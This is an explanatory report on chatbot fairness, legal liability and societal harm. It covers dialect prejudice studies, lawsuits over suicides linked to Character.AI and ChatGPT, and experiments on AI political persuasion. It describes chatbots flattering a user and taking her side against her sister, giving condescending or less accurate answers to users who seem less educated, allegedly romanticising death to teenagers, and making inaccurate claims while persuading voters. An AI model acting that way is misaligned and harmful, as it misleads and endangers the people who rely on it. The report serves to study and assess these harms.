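A user's dialect shows in their messages even if they never give a name. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked models to make hypothetical decisions about people based only on how they spoke. The models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. When race was stated explicitly, the same models expressed much more positive stereotypes about African Americans. Training on human feedback did not remove the hidden prejudice and could widen the gap between it and open prejudice, because the models learned to avoid only open racism.

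In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had two open-weight models complete sentences from Wikipedia about race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. When the instruction was written in African American English or Singaporean English, they almost never refused, and their answers were slightly closer to the original text. But those answers were also more negative, especially about politics and religion, so dialect speakers got more help but were less protected from negative content. The researchers wrote the dialect instructions with a model's help and checked them against linguistic guides, so real speakers might get different results.

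Some causes arise early in development. Haq and Saldías cite research showing that filters for "quality" and toxicity disproportionately remove African American English from training text, leaving it in as little as 0.007% of the documents in one major collection. They also cite evidence that reward models tend to score text in this dialect lower, so preference training can steer a chatbot away from it.

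Comparing languages is harder than swapping names, because a translation changes the wording, the user's likely country and often the customs that good advice should reflect. Eloundou and colleagues tested only English and acknowledge that bias can vary by language. A provider that has tested its chatbot only in English has little evidence that users writing in Korean or Portuguese get equal treatment.

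### Bias over several turns

Few identity-swap tests follow a conversation beyond the first request. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for stereotypes in longer conversations, but did not swap the user's identity. For each of 240 stereotypes, GPT-4o-mini played a user who asked related questions without stating the stereotype, adapting each question to the previous reply.

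Within five turns, Llama 3.1 8B endorsed or excused the stereotype at least once in 18.8% of conversations, compared with 4.2% when the researchers asked about it directly in a single message. The higher total does not by itself mean that the model becomes more biased as a conversation continues, because five independent chances at 4.2% would also give about 19%. The questions differed, however, so the match may be a coincidence.

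The turn-by-turn figures support this caution. The share of biased replies rose and fell without a steady trend, and models often returned to unbiased answers before giving biased ones again. Still, extending the conversations from five turns to ten revealed a first biased reply in another 8% to 11% of them. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, warns that an early biased assumption can grow stronger with each exchange. Hida and colleagues did not find this in their milder conversations, though it may happen when a user keeps pressing a prejudice. Their tests were in English and used mostly small models. GPT-4o-mini also judged the replies, agreeing moderately well with human raters.

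### The same reply for everyone

Even a chatbot that passed all these tests could be unfair, because the same words can affect people differently. Imagine that 100 people tell it they have barely slept all week and have never had so many good ideas, and ask whether to keep going. The chatbot tells them all to make the most of it and catch up on sleep at the weekend. This is harmless for 99 of them, who have a deadline or a new hobby, but the other person is entering a manic episode, which lack of sleep can make worse.

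If 1% of a chatbot's users were in crisis, and it harmed all of them but nobody else, 99% of its users would be unharmed. If men and women were equally likely to be in crisis, both groups would score 99%, and the chatbot would pass a comparison by sex. But a comparison by mental state would give 0% for users in crisis and 100% for everyone else. Average scores reveal such a gap only if someone has thought to score the harmed group separately.

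Which reply is fair depends on how much weight the worst-off user gets. Suppose the encouraging reply benefits each of the 99 by 1 unit and harms the person in crisis by h units. A cautious reply that tells everybody to stop and rest benefits each of the 99 by half a unit and does the last person no harm. The encouraging reply gives the larger total if 99 − h is more than 49.5, which is true whenever h is less than 49.5. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would choose the cautious reply even if h were only 2.

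The chatbot could also ask everyone whether it is normal for them to sleep so little and feel so well. If the question annoys each of the 99 enough to reduce their benefit by a tenth of a unit, they still get 89.1 units in total, and the chatbot can answer the last person differently. Asking is better than giving everyone the encouraging reply whenever h is more than 9.9. But it works only if the person's answer reveals the problem, and somebody in a manic episode may sincerely write that they have never felt better.

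The usual fairness principle supports some adaptation of this kind because it includes making a system usable by people with disabilities. A building that can be entered only by stairs treats all visitors alike but excludes those who can't climb them.

### When the chatbot guesses who is vulnerable

A chatbot that adapts without asking has to infer who needs different treatment. That inference is a decision about the user, so equal error rates become relevant again. Suppose a crisis detector finds 90% of crises among people who write standard English but only 60% among people who do not. If nine in ten people in crisis write standard English, the detector finds 87% overall, which looks good even though it protects the rest less well. These figures are invented, but Haq and Saldías cite evidence that automated filters disproportionately flag African American English as harmful.

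A chatbot can also patronise people when it makes a wrong inference about them. In an earlier study described by Haq and Saldías, Poole-Dayan and colleagues put short biographies of invented users before factual questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered less accurately when the biography described someone with little education, weak English or a home outside the United States. The models also withheld information and were condescending more often. The less accurate answers therefore went to users who may have had the fewest other places to check them. These models are old, but the experiment shows that adapting to a user's apparent vulnerability can make the service worse.

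The inferences are also unreliable. In the study of donated ChatGPT histories, a model misidentified half of the women as men. Even a correct guess about a group may be a poor guide to what one member wants. Some women negotiating a job want flexible hours above all, and so do some men. A chatbot could ask every candidate about caring duties and ambitions before giving advice. Its advice would then differ between users based on their answers.

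Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that there are arguments for and against tailoring replies to a user's likely background. Their own test shows how hard it is to decide when tailoring is appropriate. The test counted it as a racial stereotype when a model suggested an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. One user might find that suggestion thoughtful and another might find it insulting, and a chatbot can't tell from the name how the user will react.

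A chatbot has a stronger reason to adapt to what users write about their situation. For example, a week without sleep is a reason for care no matter who reports it. This approach still misses people who hide their distress, and it requires the chatbot to connect remarks that may be many messages apart.

### Fairness to someone outside the conversation

First-person fairness deliberately covers only the user. Eloundou and colleagues mention the problem in a footnote about a woman who asks a chatbot to help with a reference letter for a job candidate. The letter affects the candidate and the university that may hire her, but their study does not measure fairness to either.

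When a chatbot helps one person in a quarrel, the person outside the conversation may have the most to lose. Nora's chatbot would presumably have given Eva the same sympathy if Eva had started her own conversation, so by the standard of equal treatment it is fair. But Eva didn't start one, so only Nora had support and help wording a firm message at any hour. If both sisters had used the chatbot, each might have become more certain that the other was at fault.

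Taking one side can be fair. A lawyer does it openly, and the other party can hire one too. When a chatbot helps someone negotiate a salary, it need not protect the employer, who expects candidates to bargain and can refuse. Eva, by contrast, did not know that anyone was assessing her messages for signs of manipulation, and she had no chance to explain them.

Courts and disciplinary panels deal with this by hearing both sides before they decide. A chatbot cannot contact Eva, and doing so would seriously breach Nora's privacy, but it can limit what it decides. It could tell Nora that many people would find a sentence in Eva's message hurtful, while declining to call Eva manipulative based on two messages. It could also ask how Eva might describe what happened at the dinner. The chatbots in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rarely asked what the other person's side of the story might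 be.

Such even-handedness can also harm people. Someone whose partner controls their money and checks their phone may have been told for years that there are two sides to everything. If a chatbot asks them to consider the partner's point of view, it may repeat the pressure that keeps them in the relationship. But the chatbot has only the user's account, and an abuser can describe a partner's attempt to leave as cruelty. Always asking for the other side would therefore be as crude a rule as always supporting the user.

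The chatbot can choose better by considering the risk of harm. If Nora had described threats or violence, it could have helped her get to safety without first establishing who was right, since her spending a few nights elsewhere would do Eva little injustice even if Nora's account were wrong. Their quarrel about their father's care was not that urgent, so the chatbot had time to ask who had been looking after him before helping to draft a message with lasting consequences for Eva.

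## Who answers for a harmful conversation?

If Eva learned what the chatbot had told her sister, she could easily find out where to complain. Nora's chatbot passed the accountability check because its operator kept logs, ran a complaints form and had a manager in charge. But neither these measures nor the terms of use settle whether the company owes Eva anything. The terms typically warn that a chatbot makes mistakes and leave users responsible for what they do with its advice, but Eva never agreed to them.

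### Four parties to one conversation

Up to four parties shape what a chatbot writes, and each has a plausible reason to blame the others.

| Party | What it controls | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, including how readily the model agrees with people | It does not run the product or know its users |
| Application operator | System prompt, memory, age checks and warnings | It rents the model and cannot see inside it |
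| Designer of a character | The character's personality and backstory | It is often another user, who never sees the chats |
| User | What to write, when to stop and what to do next | The chatbot seemed knowledgeable and kept agreeing |

In Nora's case, preference training probably made the model agreeable, the system prompt included an instruction to be warm, and Nora described only her own side of the quarrel. Any one of these might have been harmless alone. OpenAI both develops and operates ChatGPT, so lawsuits over ChatGPT mostly concern how to divide responsibility between the company and the user. On Character.AI, where users write many of the characters, all four parties may be different people or companies.

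### Is a company bound by what its chatbot tells a customer?

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused a refund, and Moffatt went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

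In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

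Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue or misleading, and it must have been careless in making it. The customer must also have reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result. Moffatt had a screenshot of one wrong statement and receipts for two flights. Nora would struggle to show that she was given an untrue or misleading statement, because none of the replies was false. Her lawyer could argue that two weeks of one-sided sympathy were misleading as a whole, but that is much harder to show than a wrong statement about a refund policy.

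The decision is also a weak precedent. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms, but failed because it never gave the tribunal a copy of them. So the case does not settle whether well-drafted terms of use could protect a company.

### Is a chatbot's output a product or speech?

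Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. She sued the company, its two founders and Google, alleging that they had recklessly released a dangerous product to the public, including teenagers.

A family suing over a chatbot has much less to prove if the chatbot counts as a product. The maker of a defective product is strictly liable, meaning it must pay for the harm even if it was careful. A company that provides a service is usually liable only if it was careless. If the chatbot's words are protected speech, the First Amendment to the US Constitution may block the claim altogether.

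In a passage of its motion reproduced by George Mason University (2026), Character.AI compared the case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games. It also argued that product liability does not cover a service or "intangible content and ideas".

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. According to Futurism, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She also treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it.

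Conway wrote that she was not prepared to call chatbot output speech at that stage, which left the company free to argue the point again later. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represented Garcia, goes too far in reading the ruling as establishing that chatbot output is not protected speech.

Her distinction between the app and its ideas is easier to apply to a missing age check, which is clearly part of the app, than to sycophancy. A chatbot's tendency to agree comes from training, so it looks like a design feature, but users encounter it only as opinions about their lives. A court that excluded ideas from product liability would have to decide whether to treat sycophancy as part of the app's design or as ideas.

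The parties in Garcia's case agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will rule on the point in that case. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes five such settlements that month, including Garcia's. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, while Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company cited high development costs. Bankruptcy generally pauses lawsuits against a company and puts people with claims in line with its other creditors, so a family that clearly deserves compensation may get very little.

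OpenAI similarly maintains that ChatGPT is a service, and Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" do not suit product liability, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some precedent supports them, since courts have usually treated software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes. But SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* points out that the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, leaves room to treat software as a product if companies distribute it much as they do physical goods. Its argument concerns social media but fits chatbots at least as well, because a company supplies the same model to millions of people and no employee attends to any one of them.

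The EU has answered this question in its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which expressly counts software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. When technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely.

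### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT coached him. The *First Amended Complaint, Raine v. OpenAI* includes strict liability and negligence claims over the product's design and its lack of warnings, as well as claims for unfair competition and wrongful death.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had been having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited bypassing its safeguards.

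OpenAI can cite the number of referrals to argue that ChatGPT repeatedly responded properly, but the parents can argue that a product with reason to refer someone to help 100 times should not continue the conversation in the same way. The terms of use are also a weaker defence if the company did little to check whether users followed them.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025 (Batt and Dinçer, *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, 2025). On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that one judge handle 12 cases together, including the Raines' (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported this, but the Raines opposed it. The order put the cases on hold until a judge took them over and did not address whether OpenAI was liable.

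The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that 33 coordinated lawsuits were before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December 2026, and that the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. It describes a case brought by Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. Habib alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and romanticised death, and that it did not end the conversation or alert anyone when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. He counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for a good life) and "flourishing" in three sessions. A safety test would not flag either word, so part of his case depends on their repeated use.

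### Why is causation so hard to prove?

Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. If someone received 300 sympathetic replies from a chatbot, removing all of them might have changed a great deal, but removing any one would probably have changed nothing, so no single reply passes this test.

Some lawsuits, however, are about specific advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive.

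The families in the coordinated cases address this problem by blaming the chatbot's design. In their request to combine the cases, they alleged that OpenAI fostered dependence through memory, a human-like manner, sycophancy, constant prompts to continue and round-the-clock availability. The question is then what would have happened if the same person had used a better-designed chatbot.

When given the same excerpts from delusional users' chats, GPT-5.4 produced far less delusional content than GPT-4o. A family suing over a user's death could use a test like this as evidence that a safer design was possible, though a newer model does not prove that it was possible a year earlier. The test also cannot show whether the user would have acted differently after reading the safer replies.

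Prior illness makes this second half harder, because the family has to show that the illness alone would not have led to the same result. Illness is not a complete defence, since a careless company is generally responsible for harm to a fragile person even if a healthier one would have been fine. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation, although there are exceptions.

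A simple calculation shows what statistics could contribute. In a civil case, the claimant must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If using a chatbot multiplies the risk of a crisis by R, the share of users' crises that would not have happened without it is

(R − 1)/R.

Suppose a million people use a chatbot, one in 1,000 of them would have had a crisis without it, and the chatbot raises that risk by half, so that R = 1.5. There will be 1,500 crises. The chatbot caused 500 of them, but nobody can tell which, so each claimant has a one in three chance of having been harmed by it. If claimants have only statistics to rely on, they all lose and the company pays nothing. If R = 3 instead, there will be 3,000 crises and each claimant has a two in three chance. They all win, and the company also pays for the 1,000 crises that would have happened anyway.

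A court could instead award all 1,500 claimants in the first example a third of their damages, which would make the company pay for about as much harm as it caused. Courts rarely do this outside a few areas such as medical negligence. Real claimants would also have evidence besides statistics, such as chat records and relatives' testimony. But nobody knows R for any chatbot, and the companies have the data that would help to estimate it.

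### People who never used the chatbot

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Lawyers for each estate allege that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. The state case concerns her killing and the federal case concerns his suicide, according to the Daily Journal (2026). OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to pause or dismiss the federal case because the two overlapped. He refused on 13 April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything, Courthouse News reports. Two juries may therefore read much of the same chat history and disagree about what the chatbot caused.

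OpenAI has a stronger defence when a user commits a crime against a stranger. Three lawsuits concern a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, and one plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also argues that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. A search engine company could make the same argument. The defence is weaker if the conversation revealed a plan, but a duty to notice such plans would require companies to monitor many more private conversations.

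Once a company knows of a specific danger, a court can act quickly. In April 2026, a woman alleged that her former partner had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her. OpenAI suspended his account on 8 April, the day it said it first learned of the situation, and she sued the next day. On 13 April, a judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until at least 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). She did not first have to prove that the chatbot had caused his behaviour.

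Eva would probably win nothing in court. She lost contact with her sister, but she wasn't physically injured or threatened and lost no money, and courts seldom award damages for a family quarrel. Lawsuits mostly deal with the worst outcomes, so they give companies little reason to prevent milder harms, even if these are far more common.

### Negligence, product liability or a duty of care?

| Basis for liability | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty with conversations |
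|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company was careless, and this caused the harm | There is no settled standard for a careful chatbot company |
| Strict product liability | A defect in the design or warnings caused the harm | The court must accept that a chatbot is a product, and decide when agreeing too much is a defect |
| Statutory duty of care | The company failed to guard against foreseeable harm as the law requires | The wording may be vague, and a person seeking damages usually still has to prove causation |

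The sycophantic update of April 2025 would be a natural subject for a negligence claim, because OpenAI released it without testing for sycophancy. OpenAI could reply that it withdrew the update within days. A jury would have to decide what a reasonable company would have done, perhaps without being able to compare OpenAI's conduct with another company's practice.

Under strict liability, the claimant has to identify a defect but does not have to show that the company was careless. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. This test fits flattering chatbots poorly, because people in experiments often judged them to be objective. California courts also allow a second test, which weighs the risks of a design against its benefits. The second test is better suited to features such as warmth and memory, which help some users and may harm others.

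A statute could require companies to take care before anyone is hurt. In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urges Congress to make chatbot companies prevent and mitigate reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test their products for it and publish the results. The group points out that no federal law specifically requires such tests, and that companies can drop voluntary commitments when they interfere with business. Its main example is Common Sense Media's finding that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably refer teenagers in crisis to help. The group thinks OpenAI would probably have caught this failure under a duty of care.

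That may be optimistic, because a company can run the required tests and still miss what happens after weeks of conversation. But if companies had to publish their results, outsiders could at least see which situations hadn't been tested. The proposal also covers only minors, so it wouldn't protect Nora.

Character.AI argued in Garcia's case that it owed no legal duty of the kind she described, and that liability would restrict the public's right to receive speech. Two civil liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, oppose the duty of care in the proposed Kids Online Safety Act for a related reason. They expect cautious social media companies to remove lawful material that some young people need. A chatbot company with a vague duty might likewise stop its product from discussing suicide at all, even with people who have nobody else to tell.

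California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar concern in October 2025 when he vetoed a bill that would have barred companion chatbots for children if certain harms were foreseeable. He warned that the bill could lead to a total ban for minors. These objections are stronger against a duty to prevent every foreseeable harm than against a duty to test long conversations, publish the results and fix serious problems, because the latter would not dictate what a chatbot may discuss.

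### What regulators and auditors have done

State governments can avoid part of the causation problem by suing for deception. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, following one by Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main allegation as unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also allege that the company used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to build dependence, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. A state generally does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular person's death to win a deception case, only that the company misled the public, which depends more on what the company said and knew.

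In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It issued the orders under its power to study industries, so they do not accuse any company of breaking the law. Earlier that year, three organisations had sent the FTC a 67-page complaint about Replika, alleging deceptive marketing and manipulative design. As Mills reports, Italy's data protection authority later fined Replika's maker €5 million over age checks and its handling of personal data. The authority did not have to prove that any conversation had harmed anyone.

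Outside audits could show how a company's chatbot behaves before anyone sues. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. The makers of Character.AI and Replika are not among the six. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so it is not yet clear whether the auditors will have to examine conversations with users.

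An audit limited to internal controls could easily miss the problem. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, an auditor could have confirmed that the company had run its safety tests and that the results were mostly good. To find the problem, the auditor would have had to ask which tests were missing, or read a sample of long conversations with the users' consent or with their identities removed.

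## What harm can acceptable conversations do to society?

An auditor could read Nora's whole chat history and a thousand others, find nothing objectionable, and still miss some kinds of harm. A chatbot might badly hurt one person in a million, or shift everyone's opinions slightly in the same direction. Most of the usual checks look at one user at a time, and an auditor wouldn't detect either harm from one user's records.

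### How small effects add up

Suppose a billion people each have one conversation a day with a chatbot, and one conversation in ten million leads to a serious injury. Each user's risk over a year is about one in 27,000, which many people would accept for a useful product. Across all users, though, there are 100 injuries a day, or 36,500 a year. A developer who tests 100,000 conversations has a 99% chance of finding none that would lead to a serious injury, and would have to test about 30 million for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

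Scale multiplies a chatbot's benefits as well as its harms, so scale alone does not make a chatbot harmful. If the same chatbot prevented two injuries in every ten million conversations, withdrawing it would leave more people injured. The developer's test would almost certainly miss this benefit too.

Changes of opinion can cancel out, so their combined effect depends on their direction as well as their number. Suppose ten million voters ask a chatbot about an election between two parties, and 1% of them switch sides because of it. If each switch is equally likely to go either way, the gap between the parties typically changes by only about 630 votes. If all 100,000 switch to the same party, the gap changes by 200,000 votes, or 2% of the total. Even a 55–45 split among the switchers would change it by 20,000. A given voter has the same 1% chance of switching in every case.

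There is a general formula for this. Suppose each of N users moves by s points, up or down with equal probability, and ρ is the correlation between any two users' movements. The typical size (standard deviation) of the average movement is

s · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

With ten million users and s = 1, the average typically moves by 0.0003 points if users move independently (ρ = 0), by 0.1 points if ρ is 0.01, and by 1 point if everyone moves together (ρ = 1). So when there are many users, even a very weak correlation moves the average much more than independent changes would. A few companies' models answer very many people, and any habit the models share can create such a correlation.

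A fairness test that compares the replies given to a man and a woman cannot detect a slant that appears in both. Sycophancy is even harder to detect from average opinion, because it pushes people towards what they already think. If it moved two equal-sized opposing groups one point further in their own directions, average opinion would stay the same, but the groups would be two points further apart.

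### Chatbots that try to persuade

The largest effects on opinion come from experiments in which researchers instructed a chatbot to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *Science*) tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, using 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

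The chatbots moved people by 9.4 points on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Chatbots were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence. Those chatbots moved people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. A campaign could therefore persuade millions of people without knowing anything about them, and their opinions would all move in the same direction.

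The more persuasive chatbots also tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points if they disagreed at first. Nearly 30% of the claims made under those settings were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

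False claims do not seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people any better. More likely, a chatbot makes more mistakes when it makes many claims in a conversation. If so, a company could make its chatbot more truthful without making it much less persuasive.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that promoted candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Similar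 experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about ten points.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the chatbots' effect in the United States remained after a month. It also reports that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although all the chatbots had instructions to stick to facts.

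Vargiu and Nai compare these shifts with political advertising, which probably changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The shifts were measured on a rating scale, but Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day, which is closer to a vote choice. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with her chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 after a conversation with his. In Canada, a chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre raised his share by 7.2 points when it could use facts and by 2.5 when it was told to avoid them. All of these figures are voting intentions stated just after the conversation.

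Newer models may be more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and a group of elite debaters that included four world champions.

### From an experiment to an election

People in these experiments had agreed to take part, whereas a voter can ignore a campaign's chatbot. Participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). Those in the British experiments could stop after two rounds without losing their fee but continued for seven on average, so they probably found the conversations interesting. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot, and consider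 this perhaps the most important limit on chatbots' influence.

Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves its users by 9.4 points, 40% of that shift lasts until election day, and one voter in 20 uses it. Average opinion in the electorate would then move by roughly 0.2 points (9.4 × 0.4 × 0.05). A rival campaign with an equally good chatbot could cancel most of that. The shift could still decide a very close election, but it is far smaller than the experimental results suggest.

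General-purpose chatbots do not have to attract an audience in this way. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users, or roughly one adult in five, search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). These chatbots normally have no instructions to promote a candidate, so each conversation probably has less influence. Their effect on the public depends largely on whether their answers lean the same way.

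### Do chatbots favour the status quo?

Seth Wynes and colleagues tested whether 11 models favor existing conditions over change, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026). They wrote more than 7,500 questions about cars, recipes, home heating and climate-related policy, and sent each to at least six of the models.

The clearest result comes from the policy questions in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026). The six models tested supported a plan about 70% of the time if it already existed and 34% of the time if it was new. In one example, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but when the pause was already in place, it advised against repealing it. The researchers varied the size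 of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and collected 28,800 replies.

ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of support were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two percentages alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5 (0.70/0.30 divided by 0.34/0.66), so the larger figure presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the dilemmas.

The choice of chatbot accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so a minister who asked a second chatbot for another opinion would often get the same bias twice. Small effects add up when biases are correlated in this way.

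But the researchers found no strong sign of the bias in advice about recipes or home heating. A preference for existing policy can also be sensible, because change has its own drawbacks and an old policy has usually survived some criticism. Wynes accepts that this caution may be good in other fields, as with proven medical advice, but considers it a problem for the climate, where he thinks change is necessary.

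A bias towards the status quo also pushes countries towards different policies. The chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada, but in both countries less often than people were already buying them. If people followed this advice, it would slow change in each country without necessarily making the two more alike.

### Party politics

Findings about party politics depend heavily on what researchers ask models to do. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), eight models averaged 16.4 out of 20 on liberal traits and 9.3 on conservative ones in role-played scenarios, and they agreed closely on nearly every trait. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), 66 models also leaned left on a Swiss policy questionnaire, but when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, they agreed most with centrist parties.

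Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports a similar result from Sweden, where researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues. Most of the models ended up near the centre of Swedish politics, while Grok differed significantly on migration, crime and gender. Real decisions and writing tasks are closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, so these two results are probably a better guide to what users see. A shared pull towards the centre could calm politics, or it could make unusual but good ideas harder to find.

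Models from different companies can also give the same advice because they draw on the same sources. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) tested five models from three companies with 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's 2026 general election. For voters with left-leaning views, all five converged on the Japanese Communist Party, which tests of each model's general political attitudes would not have predicted. According to Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026), the researchers attribute this convergence to which sources the models could access.

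Memory can make a chatbot slant its answers differently for each user. For CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people in five US states asked the same questions in their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterm elections, twice with memory on and twice with it off. According to the paper's full title, the answer "depends on who's asking". If a chatbot leans towards what each user already believes, the main risk is that people become more divided, not that average opinion shifts. This is not certain to happen, since Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary chatbot advice brought people's decisions closer together.

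### Will people's ideas become more alike?

Preference training could make ideas and writing more uniform. In the earlier example, it turned a 60–40 split among raters into odds of 58 to 1. If chatbots matched the raters' split, two users who asked the same question would get the same kind of reply 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). With the trained chatbot, they would do so about 97% of the time.

Conversations that do little harm to any single user can still make a group's work less varied. If 100 students each ask a chatbot for an essay topic, all of them may get a better one than they would have thought of, but the class may end up writing about only five topics.

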